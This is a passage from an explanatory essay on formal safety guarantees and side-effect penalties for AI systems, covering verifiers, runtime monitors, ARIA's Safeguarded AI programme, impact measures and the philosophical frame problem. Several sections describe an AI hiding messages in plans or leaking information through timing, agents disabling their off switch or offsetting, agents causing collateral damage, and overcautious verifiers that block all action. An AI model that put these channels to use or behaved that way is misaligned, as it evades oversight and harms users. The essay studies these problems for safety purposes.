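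Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, proposed a simpler approach in a comment under Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would establish only that the machine can't make any others. This leaves the biological question to the board, and the machine couldn't make any useful sequence that the board hasn't reviewed.

In another comment there, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that "non-vacuous" sound overapproximations are feasible. An overapproximation is *vacuous* if it allows so much that nothing useful follows, like the creek with no limit on chlorine. No general result shows whether useful limits exist, and the answer probably differs between domains. Ammann considers the approach best suited to areas with solid science and little chaos, such as power grids and supply chains, and doesn't recommend it for chatbots.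 Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but about the dangers of advanced AI in general when they discuss importance.

### Limiting what reaches people

Another commenter asked Ammann how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. This matters because the approach is meant for AI systems that might be able to manipulate the people who read their output. Such a system could hide a message in the details of a plan that meets the specification.

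Ammann's remedy is to require a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The AI can then only give the one right answer or decline to answer, so its choice conveys at most one bit. At the water plant, three of the six orders of the actions reach the goal, because the only requirement is that the tank be filled after the flush. An AI that is free to choose among them can convey log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The engineers could remove this freedom by asking for the one that comes first alphabetically. That is disinfect, flush, fill, which is plan B, so a proof of uniqueness can stop hidden messages without keeping chlorine out of the creek.

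One reader extended Ammann's idea into an overapproximation of psychology. If we assume people are safe from manipulation by fewer than N bits, they should use the AI at most N times. Like the limit on chlorine, this doesn't require knowing how the manipulation would work. But the reader pointed out that nobody knows a good value for N, and that information can also escape through routes that a limit on answers would miss, such as how long the AI takes to answer or how much energy it uses.

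### Monitors and fallback controllers

Supporters also propose a *runtime monitor*, which compares measurements with the model's predictions while the system operates. If the two differ, the model may be wrong, and a simpler, more cautious controller takes over. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching the AI off is not always safe. For example, a self-driving car in traffic needs a backup system that can bring it to a stop. This backup has a more limited specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the car's surroundings.

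Ammann's example of a useful but imperfect model is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the soft rubber and the ball was the hardest part to model, and the developers approximated it with three extra springs. The robot was good enough to beat most human players, so its explicit world model was a success. It doesn't provide a safety guarantee, because nobody has certified how far the approximation can be from reality, but a monitor could detect a difference and switch to a backup.

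Ammann also describes a design called the *black-box simplex architecture*, in which the verifier only has to prove that the backup controller can still rescue the system, not that the AI controller is safe in the long run. Suppose the plant's tank holds 100 units of water and can gain up to 10 per minute. The backup controller closes the intake, which takes one minute. A level of 90 or less is recoverable, because even in the worst case the tank won't overflow before the intake closes.

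If the level is 78, the AI may control the next minute, since the level will be at most 88 afterwards. At 88, another minute under the AI could bring it to 98, from which the backup might not prevent an overflow, so the backup takes over at 88 and the level rises to at most 98. The verifier can do this without analyzing the AI's strategy or looking more than two minutes ahead.

Monitors can raise the lower limit considerably. Suppose the model is wrong with probability 0.001 per step, and a monitor and backup together prevent harm in nine out of ten such cases. The chance of an uncorrected error falls to 0.0001 per step, and the lower limit over 1,000 steps rises from 37 to about 90 percent.

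The guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor tests whether it is. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but he goes too far when he remarks that it would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. His remark does show that the system's safety depends on the monitor and the backup as well as the proof, so the engineers need evidence for those too.

A monitor can detect only what its sensors measure, so sensors on the tank, the pipes and the filter raise no alarm when plan B runs. A chlorine sensor in the creek would raise one only after the chlorine had arrived, when no backup controller could bring it back. A sensor inside the drain, before the last valve, would detect the chlorine early enough to stop it, but only someone who already knew about the creek would install one there.

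The definition of "recoverable" has the same weakness. A tank at 90 units is recoverable, but a creek full of dead fish may not be, and the verifier checks only the tank.

### Short horizons

Dickson expects guarantees to hold at best "over short periods of time". Ammann replies that short guarantees can still be very useful. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.

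Shorter periods help only if people or sensors learn something between them. With ε at 0.001, the lower limit for a 10-step period is 99 percent, but 100 such periods in a row have a combined limit of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, the same as for one period of 1,000 steps. If the water level can drift from its predicted value by 1 unit per minute, an hour without measurements leaves an uncertainty of 60 units in either direction. With a measurement every minute, the uncertainty never exceeds 1 unit.

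A short horizon also excludes later effects. If the certificate covers ten minutes and the chlorine takes an hour to reach the creek, even a model that includes the creek will show it clean when the period ends. The next certificate's period starts with the chlorine already on its way. To avoid this, the specification would have to limit what enters the drain during the ten minutes, or require the system to end each period in a state from which no later harm follows.

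### The risk of approving nothing

An overly cautious verifier may block every action, including harmless ones. When a commenter raised this worry in an online discussion of the paper, Dalrymple agreed that the approach is most likely to fail by producing an AI system that does nothing. He still expects that people can specify some ambitious tasks without paralyzing the system. His example is robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that talk to people only by following a tightly structured script.

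The specification in the example is workable because it lists the things to protect, restricts the robots' contact with people to something a modeller can describe, and doesn't require a proof that the robots harm nothing at all.

Doing nothing isn't automatically safe either. A water plant whose AI can't get any plan approved will eventually leave the town without water. In the first row of the chlorine table, every option failed the specification, including doing nothing, so the operators would have to choose a default without a certificate. They could return to the procedure they used before they had the AI, but its safety would rest on experience rather than proof.

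If the verifier approves too few plans, engineers will also have an incentive to narrow the model's limits. They may have good reasons, such as a new pressure test, or they may simply want the plan to pass. The proof is equally valid in both cases, so an outside reviewer has to ask where each limit came from.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this unfair, since the paper was less than a year old and several funded projects would soon test the approach. Many of these belonged to Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple directed at Britain's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

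ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. One part of the programme would develop a language for world models, specifications and proofs. A second would use machine learning to help experts build the models, and the third would apply the results to real problems.

The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) described two of the nine application projects in the £59 million programme. One would analyse automated business processes using probabilistic models and PRISM, an existing verification toolset. The other, SAGEflex, would use AI to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid. Its researchers planned to write safety specifications and a series of test problems, because the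 lack of guarantees had kept grid operators from adopting the method. The announcement describes what each project would model but reports no results.

The programme then changed direction. In a November 2025 interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple described the decision to stop selecting a team for the original machine-learning part, which was meant to develop a general-purpose workflow. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists that part as cancelled. Dalrymple also widened the work on tools from controlling physical systems to other areas, including software and hardware verification.

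According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, Dalrymple told the Guardian in January 2026 that the science needed to make advanced AI systems reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He said the next best option was to control and mitigate the downsides. He has since moved from directing the programme to advising it, according to ARIA.

ARIA updated the programme's plan in May 2026 to focus on tools for mathematical assurance and on cybersecurity. In a new funding call, open until July, it asked which ambitious, security-critical systems people could verify today. The agency attributes the change to rapid progress in AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* cites Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilding a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. ARIA now wants groups of AI agents to produce verified software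 and other verified products at a similar pace.

The change moves the programme's main effort towards software, where a verifier can inspect most of the routes by which one thing affects another. It doesn't show that useful sound models of physical systems are impossible, and ARIA still lists balancing energy grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials among the possible uses. The dispute between Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds is mainly about physical systems, so projects like SAGEflex are a better test of it. Even with a sound model of the grid, if the specification covered only voltages and power flows, a controller could satisfy it by switching off heat pumps and leaving some homes cold.

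## Penalising change without listing what matters

Some researchers would discourage side effects like these cold homes by penalising an AI system for change of any kind. People would state the task, and the penalty would discourage every other change, so nobody would have to think of the heat pumps, a vase or the creek. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) argue in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that an action can have too many effects for designers to penalise each bad one individually.

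The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the *agent*) learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. At every step the agent receives

task reward − β · d(s, s′),

where s is the current state of the world, s′ is a *baseline* state to compare it with, d measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the price of change.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* uses two tasks to explain why penalising irreversible changes is better than banning them. A robot crossing a room can take a short detour around a vase, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs, so a ban would rule out omelettes. Suppose the penalty for breaking things is 5 points, the detour loses the robot 1 point, and the omelette earns it 50. The robot will then avoid the vase and break the eggs. But it will also break the vase whenever doing so gains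 it more than 5 points, so its behaviour depends heavily on β, which sets the size of the penalty.

### Choosing a baseline

The obvious baseline is the starting state, which works as long as only the agent changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues showed what happens otherwise in a small grid world where a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. The agent has to reach a certain square, and can get there equally fast with or without pushing the dish off the belt. Eating the sushi would be an irreversible change from the starting state, so the agent can lower its penalty by pushing the dish off before the person eats it. The researchers call this *interference*. At the water plant, the same penalty would give an AI a reason to close the town's supply pipe, because the level in the tank falls as people drink the water.

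The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The person eats the sushi in that history too, so the agent isn't penalised for it. But in another grid world, a vase is moving towards the end of a belt, where it will fall and break. The agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent can therefore do best by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. An AI at the plant would have a similar reason to clean the filter, collect the reward and dirty the filter again.

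The *stepwise inaction* baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is then penalised only once for saving the vase, when it earns the reward, and it gains nothing by putting the vase back.

This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline includes the damage too. Krakovna and colleagues solve this by letting both versions of the world run on with the agent idle and comparing the two futures. Plan B at the plant would need this comparison because its chlorine may take an hour to reach the creek.

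Even so, doing nothing is sometimes a terrible baseline. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, and a penalty measured against that crash would not count coffee spilled on the seats. Following the road would be a better baseline, but the researchers note that such baselines are hard to define without referring to the task.

### Measuring how much has changed

Krakovna and colleagues measure change by which states the agent can still reach. The reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y), is γᴺ if the fastest route takes N steps, and 0 if there is no route. Here γ is a number such as 0.99, which gives a state ten steps away a reachability of about 0.9.

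One possible measure is 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. The researchers therefore proposed *relative reachability*, the average loss of reachability over all states x:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. For example, a room with three vases, each whole or broken, has eight states. While all the vases are whole, the agent can reach all eight. After it breaks one vase, only four are left, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 4/8. After it breaks all three, only one is left, and the penalty is 7/8. More damage now costs more, although here each further vase costs only half as much as the one before.

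The researchers tested the measures on the two conveyor-belt worlds and on a third world, where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner for good, and a slightly longer one leaves it where the agent can still move it. Each agent practised for 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 repetitions. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. These are the results for relative reachability with γ = 0.99:

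| World | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Vase on the belt | 0.98 | high | 0 | high |
| Box | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

In the first two worlds, the wrong baseline made the agent behave worse than it did without any penalty. The results in the table also somewhat overstate how well the method works. For each world, the researchers chose the penalty weight β that gave the best score on the designers' true preferences, which included the vase and the sushi, so they used knowledge of what mattered to set the penalty. They also gave the agent a perfect simulator of what happens when it does nothing. They present the work as a proof of concept.

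*Attainable utility preservation* generalises the measure from reaching states to pursuing goals. Alexander Turner and two co-authors introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer picks N auxiliary goals, which can be arbitrary, and the agent receives

task reward − (λ/N) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could still earn for goal i if it took action a in state s and did its best afterwards. Like β, λ sets how heavily change is penalised. The argument is that an agent that stays equally able to pursue many arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue the correct one, which nobody has written down.

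The vertical bars mean that the penalty is as large for a gain in ability as for an equal loss. Krakovna and colleagues found a reason to penalise gains in an environment where an agent could finish its task by disabling its off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for gains as well left it alone. However, penalising gains also discourages improvements that people want.

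### Green cells in SafeLife

The early tests used worlds with a few dozen states. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid and earns rewards for tasks such as building grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. The grid also contains patterns of green cells, which don't affect the reward. The agent can destroy these patterns, and it can disturb moving ones just by approaching them. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of a run with where they would have been without the agent.

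Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary goal that nobody designed. Their agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make this number large. For the next million steps, the agent learned how well it could pursue that goal from different situations. In the last 3.9 million steps, it learned its real task, with a penalty for changing its ability to pursue the auxiliary goal. The schedule differed on some of the harder tasks. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without the penalty.

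| Task | Side effects relative to no penalty | Reward relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, simplest version | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar |
| Build grey cells among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build grey cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The researchers also tried penalising the agent for every cell that differed from its initial state. On the three tasks where little changes by itself, this crude penalty reduced the reward but protected the green cells well, and on two of the three it protected them better than the auxiliary goal did. On the fourth task, the agent wandered erratically and usually received no reward.

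These results are impressive for a method that is given no information about green cells. But Turner and colleagues tested each agent in the same eight environments it had trained in, and side effects tended to increase when they used more environments. The results also depended heavily on the penalty weight λ. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

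More recently, Nayebi (2025) tried to avoid guessing how much weight to give the impact penalty by ranking an assistant's goals, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. Deferring to people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth all rank above low impact, which ranks above the task. The penalty compares the expected values of the auxiliary goals before and after an action, given the assistant's beliefs, so the assistant doesn't need to observe the complete state.

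Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the penalty during use, raising it after harm and lowering it otherwise. This provably keeps the long-run rate of harm near or below a chosen target if someone observes the harm and the fallback action is harmless. They consider the method less suited to rare catastrophes. At the plant, if nobody reported dead fish, such a system would become slightly less cautious after every run of plan B.

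### Counting changed facts, or asking first

Planners that work with explicit facts, like the one at the water plant, can also minimise side effects. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) translates side effects into costs, so an ordinary cost-minimising planner can look for the least disruptive plan that reaches the goal. In one of its examples, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and the oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The truck can cause less disruption by cleaning up a few of the oily squares than by driving straight there.

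The simplest planner minimises the number of fluents that change. Others minimise the number of goals that other agents can no longer reach, either at all or by following their usual policies. These planners separate harmful changes from harmless ones based on whether the changes obstruct other agents, but somebody has to supply the list of agents and their possible goals.

An agent can also ask the user what it may change. In *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), the agent may change only those features of its environment that the user has explicitly permitted it to. This restriction can rule out good plans, so the agent may ask about a few more features. It chooses the questions that minimise its *maximum regret*, the most it could lose by not having asked about everything.

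*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up, covers cases where the agent has no safe plan at first. For example, every path to a switch may disturb some object, so the robot asks whether it may move a certain box. The agent aims to ask as few questions as possible, on average, before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

Permission lists now play a large part in tests of language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have studied these agents' side effects mostly at evaluation time. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends a separate check for unrequested effects, because a grading rubric can't list every way a task might go wrong.

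*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes such a check for 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a set of changes the user has authorised, and a program counts every other change the agent makes as *collateral damage*. For example, an agent asked to cancel one meeting in a series may cancel the whole series. Of 2,211 runs with eleven models, 15.2 percent caused collateral damage. The rate ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

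Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before changing anything. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1 percent of the runs that achieved the goal also made an unauthorised change. That is a better estimate of how often a test of task success alone would miss a side effect here, though the eleven models don't include the latest ones. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports lower rates on tasks that asked only for information, where any change was unrequested. One agent made changes in 9 of 465 such tasks and another in 2 of 466.

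These checks rely on people writing down what may change in each task, so they don't measure change in general. The closest recent test of a penalty is in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), where language-model agents do favours for one another and some favours harm an absent team. Penalising harmful favours cut the rate of harm in the risky cases from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but also cut the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5 to 70.5 percent. Because the penalty applied to a victim specified in advance, the result shows what penalising a known harm can do but provides no evidence about harms that nobody has listed.

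### Dalrymple's status quo penalty

In his list of core AI safety problems, Dalrymple proposes lowering a plan's score the more the world diverges from the *status quo trajectory*, the course events would take if no powerful AI system acted. This applies the inaction baseline to a whole history. Dalrymple recognises that it creates a bad incentive. If the predicted status quo includes a street fair on Saturday, the AI has a reason to make sure the fair takes place, even if the organisers change their minds.

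Dalrymple's remedy is to make the model deeply uncertain about people by treating their behaviour as nondeterministic, like that of the operator who may open the intake. He expects that not interfering would then be the best way to limit the *maximum* divergence. The commenter who raised the problem of butterfly effects also asked how Dalrymple would define divergence and how this uncertainty would keep the AI from interfering.

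The post contains no formula, but there is a natural reading on which the remedy works in simple cases. Let H be the set of ways the townspeople might be disposed to behave, and charge plan p

max over h in H of d(world with p and h, world with no AI and h).

If the AI leaves the organisers alone, they do the same thing in both worlds, whatever h is, so the fair adds nothing to the penalty. If the AI forces the fair to go ahead, there is some h in H for which the organisers would have cancelled it. The two worlds differ for that h, so the AI is now penalised for forcing the fair.

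Useful plans affect people even when the AI isn't trying to control anyone. A repaired water supply changes when people shower and what they talk about, and H may include organisers who would cancel a fair over something that small. If H is wide enough, nearly every useful plan has the same terrible worst case, so the penalty is no help in choosing a gentle plan over a ruthless one. Narrowing H means somebody has to justify the predictions about people that the remedy was meant to avoid.

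Another commenter suggested *path-specific objectives*, which *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) develops in detail. The score counts only an action's effects along chosen causal paths. Suppose residents make 100 complaints a week about their water, and an AI has to reduce that number. Repairing pipes would cut it to 40, and persuading residents that complaining is pointless would cut it to 20. To remove the incentive for persuasion, the designers compute the score as if the residents' willingness to complain had stayed at its status quo level. Persuasion is then scored at 100 complaints and repairs at 40, so the AI repairs the pipes.

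The commenter pointed out that the AI would have no incentive to control such variables, but also none to keep them the same. This would not protect the creek, because a score that holds the creek at its status quo value does not count the chlorine from plan B. The designers also have to name the variables, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

In the online discussion of the guaranteed safe AI paper, a commenter worried that a cautious AI might lock the world into whatever path looked least harmful. Dalrymple replied by suggesting a different comparison. The AI could take the futures that the model predicts without its intervention, keep those in which the goal is met, and choose the plan whose outcomes diverge least from them. An AI that fixed many other facts in place would be penalised for doing so.

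Suppose the model includes the creek, and in ordinary weeks that end with the plant in good order, the creek stays clean 90 percent of the time. A standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives these penalties:

| Plan | Chance that the creek stays clean | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Always dirties the creek | 0% | log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 3.3 bits |
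| Never dirties the creek | 100% | log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits |
| Dirties it in one week out of ten | 90% | 0 bits |

The penalty strongly discourages the first plan, although nobody has said that a clean creek is good. But it favours occasional pollution over none. The commenter made this objection in general terms, calling the penalty a "two-edged sword". No specification captures everything people care about, so there are many unstated facts that they want to be very likely. A penalty on making extra facts certain also discourages making these facts very likely.

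### Scoring plans A and B

Suppose the plant starts with an empty tank, undisinfected pipes and a dirty filter. Its three fluents allow eight states, all reachable from the start. After either plan, only the final state and the same state with an empty tank are reachable, because no action makes the filter dirty or the pipes undisinfected. With γ = 1, relative reachability therefore gives both plans a final penalty of 6/8. The stepwise baseline gives the same total, because it penalises each action by the fraction of states that action makes unreachable, and no later action makes them reachable again. The planner that counts changed fluents counts three changes in each plan.

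Attainable utility could give the two plans different scores, because they pass through different states on the way. For example, an auxiliary goal that rewards early disinfection would separate their scores. But each plan would score the same as it does here in the town where the drain leads to a sealed holding tank, so the difference between the plans would have nothing to do with the fish.

The result changes if the modeller adds CreekClean, with the rule that flushing disinfected pipes makes it false. There are now 16 states, and 10 are reachable from a clean start. Plan A leaves 3 of those 10 reachable and plan B leaves 2, so the penalties are 7/16 and 8/16. The planner selects plan A, even though the goal doesn't mention the creek. The penalties differ by only 1/16, so a small advantage of plan B on the task itself could outweigh the difference.

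A general penalty can therefore protect variables that are in the model but missing from the specification, like the number of payment requests in AppWorld, but it doesn't help with variables that the model omits. Asking for permission doesn't help with these either, because an agent whose features are the tank, the pipes and the filter can't ask about the creek.

In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise define a side effect as a change in the real world, whether or not the model can represent it. They hope that models learned from data will have much larger vocabularies than handwritten ones and so expose more side effects. They argue that this will require researchers to put more effort into learning effects unrelated to the current goal.

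### When an omitted effect leaves a trace

The SafeLife results suggest a way to protect things that nobody has named. The green cells weren't part of the reward, but the agent could see them, and the penalty was based on what it saw. At the plant, a penalty based on camera images might protect the creek in the same way if a camera happened to show it. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying something tends to reduce the agent's ability to pursue many different goals, which would explain why a single arbitrary goal worked. But the choice of goal still mattered. When they replaced the learned number with a random combination of what the agent saw, side effects fell by 48 percent on the task with randomly appearing cells and hardly at all on the task of removing red ones.

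An omitted effect can also show up as a loss of ability. If the chlorine kills waterweed that later clogs the intake, an agent that has experienced this may learn that plan B makes the tank harder to fill, even if it has no concept of a creek. The deaths of the fish would not show up this way, because they make no task at the plant harder.

If the auxiliary goals depend only on the agent's actions and observations, such a penalty could detect exactly those effects that change the probability of something the agent could later observe. Suppose the chlorine makes no difference to any later observation, whatever the agent does. Then every such goal is exactly as attainable with the chlorine as without it, and the penalty is the same. If the chlorine does change the probability of some observation after some series of actions, then at least one goal becomes easier or harder to achieve, namely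 taking those actions and making that observation.

Every observable effect changes how achievable some goal is, but that goal may not be among the ones the designers chose. Even if it is, the penalty averages the changes across all the chosen goals. With 1,000 goals, each scored from 0 to 1, the average change is only 0.001 if one goal goes from certain success to impossible and the other 999 stay the same.

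Turner and colleagues prove a stronger result, which limits how much of the true goal's value an agent can destroy if it can return to its starting state. If the agent can get back in k steps and rewards are never negative, it can then proceed as it could have at the start, so it keeps at least γᵏ of the original value. For ten steps and γ = 0.99, that is about 90 percent. But many environments change irreversibly, so the agent often cannot return. The result also requires the agent to restore the *whole* state, so resetting the plant's three fluents would not be enough if the fish were still gone.

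A person can supply information that the observations lack. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise mention a planning method that lets the user choose from several different plans, and they note that the user may know about effects the model can't represent. An operator who knows where the drain leads could compare plans A and B and choose A. But people can't always spare the effort, and the operator would have to think of the creek while reading two lists of the same three actions.

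## Whether what matters can be listed at all

Outside computer memory, nearly every method so far protects the creek only if somebody thinks of it. Several philosophers have argued that better engineering won't change this, because nobody can tell in advance which facts will matter. They were writing about how robots and people reason, not about safety certificates, so their arguments need some adapting to apply here.

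### Three robots and a bomb

The best-known statement of the problem is a story in Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but does not work out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off while it is proving that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. A third robot, R2D1, can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones and is supposed to ignore the latter. The bomb goes off while it is still adding irrelevant consequences to its list of things to ignore.

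R1 makes the same mistake as a STRIPS-style planner whose list of an action's effects leaves one out. Logicians can now handle this case with a causal law under which whatever rests on a wagon moves with it.

R1D1 had a different problem, which more knowledge would not have solved. Dennett imagines that it knows the probability of every effect it could detect. It believes that the wheels will make an audible noise with probability 0.7864, that there will be no live elephants in the room with probability 0.999996, and that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon with probability 0.997. Nothing marks the belief about the bomb as the one to act on. Because a robot could have all the right beliefs and still fail to use the right one in time, Dennett concludes that the wider frame problem is more than the old problem of induction, which is how to justify beliefs about the future.

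A verifier has two advantages over R1D1. It usually has no deadline like R1D1's bomb, and it can work backwards from the specification. To check whether the tank will be full, regression examines only what affects the tank. It never reaches the colour of the walls, so it doesn't need a list of things to ignore.

But regression can skip the walls only because somebody has already decided what to check. If the robots' specification were "the battery ends up away from the bomb", regression would reveal R1's mistake in one step, but the plan would pass if the specification were "the battery ends up outside the room". The water plant's specification doesn't mention the creek, so regression skips it just as it skips the walls.

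Dennett also explains why people don't notice how much they leave out. Someone who plans a midnight snack assumes the plan will work "other things being equal", a phrase that is useful because nobody has to say which other things. A certificate must instead state those things explicitly in its premises, as the closure assumption does, so that people can check whether the premises are true.

### When to stop thinking

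Fodor raised a more basic problem than the robots' shortage of time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that anything could be relevant to the consequences of an action, just as anything could be relevant to a scientific theory. A robot can safely assume that the rest of the world is unchanged only after it has found everything its action changed, and nothing indicates when it has done so. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

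Fast search doesn't solve this problem. The encyclopedia points out that a search engine can find every page containing both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, but somebody must first suspect that the two are related. Similarly, an engineer at the plant could find out in a minute what chlorine does to trout, but would first have to think of checking.

The history of refrigeration supports Fodor. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 because they were neither poisonous nor flammable, unlike the gases they replaced. Chemists realised only in the 1970s that these compounds destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. A certificate from 1930 could have proved that a refrigerator would not poison its owner or start a fire, but no expert of the time would have thought to include the ozone layer.

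The philosopher and AI critic Hubert Dreyfus argued that even a good list for each type of situation would not be enough. Dreyfus (2007) recounts in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that the AI researcher Marvin Minsky proposed storing the normally relevant facts in descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party. But a program has to recognise that it is at a birthday party before it can use that description. To do so, it has to pick out the relevant features of the scene, which requires another description, and so on.

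Safety specifications have a similar problem. A specification for routine maintenance is suitable only under routine conditions. Suppose a drought has nearly dried up the creek and made it the town's emergency water supply. Five grams of chlorine, which were harmless to the fish before, may now matter. The engineers could add a rule that selects a stricter specification during droughts, but they would also have to think of the other conditions that call for one, such as the weeks when the fish spawn.

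A common reply is that people also have to stop thinking, and usually manage to. They sometimes stop too early, as novice chess players do, but stopping when time is short isn't irrational. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain *where* to stop. Steven Pinker makes a better objection in *So How Does the Mind Work*, which is that Fodor's examples of open-ended reasoning are achievements of the scientific community over millennia, a much higher standard than everyday common sense. If he is right, the ozone layer example shows only that science is hard.

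Pinker's objection works well as a defence of computational theories of the mind, but it does little to support the case for certificates. If a certificate only has to match a sensible person's judgement, that person's list of what matters is enough. But supporters of certificates want a stronger guarantee about a powerful AI system, so they need something closer to the standard that Pinker considers too high.

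Even if anything could be relevant, as Fodor argues, a list of what matters may still be complete. His argument shows only that no list comes with a proof of its completeness. The engineers may write down the tank, the pipes, the filter and the creek, and these may be all that plan A affects in any way people care about, but the engineers can't prove it by examining the list.

They could instead limit what leaves the plant. If no water, gas, heat or information crossed the fence in amounts that could matter to anything, nobody would need a list of the things outside. But such a plant couldn't supply water. A limit on amounts also depends on what the substance can do, since even the refrigerators each leaked only a small amount of gas.

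### Fridgeons and grue

Whether most things stay the same when somebody acts depends on which properties one counts. Fodor illustrates this separate difficulty with fridgeons, particles that gain or lose a property whenever he switches his fridge on or off.

Suppose a model of the plant has 10 fluents and a plan that fills the tank changes 3 of them, so 70 percent stay the same. If the modeller adds 1,000 fluents about distant mountains, the same plan leaves 99.7 percent unchanged. If the modeller instead adds 1,000 invented fluents that each change when the tank fills, the same plan leaves less than 1 percent unchanged.

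The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this closely resembles a puzzle about induction by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies only to green things before a certain time and only to blue things after it. Every green emerald examined before that time is also grue, so the same observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two statements predict different colours for emeralds after that time. Anyone who prefers the first prediction must already prefer to describe things as "green" rather than "grue".

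The same trick works on the law of inertia. A creek is "cleen" if it is free of chlorine before noon on Friday or full of chlorine after that. By the law of inertia, a clean creek that nobody touches stays clean. But on Friday morning a clean creek is also cleen, so the law applied to "cleen" implies that the creek will fill with chlorine at noon by itself. If plan B flushes the pipes exactly at noon, the creek stays cleen throughout, so the frame axiom "flushing leaves Cleen as it was" is true even though the flushing kills the fish.

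So a certificate that nothing else changes means nothing until somebody has chosen a vocabulary. But the argument doesn't show that people usually choose badly. No engineer would choose "cleen", and scientists have gone on making good predictions since Goodman published his puzzle.

Ordinary measurements can cause the same trouble. Suppose a specification limits the average rate at which chlorine enters the creek over a year. Plan B releases about 500 grams in an hour. Averaged over the 8,760 hours of a year, that is less than 0.06 grams an hour, which may be far below the limit. The highest hourly rate is 8,760 times as large. Both measurements are legitimate, and regulators often use averages of this kind, but what happened to the fish can be seen only from the hourly rate.

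### Young's argument from information theory

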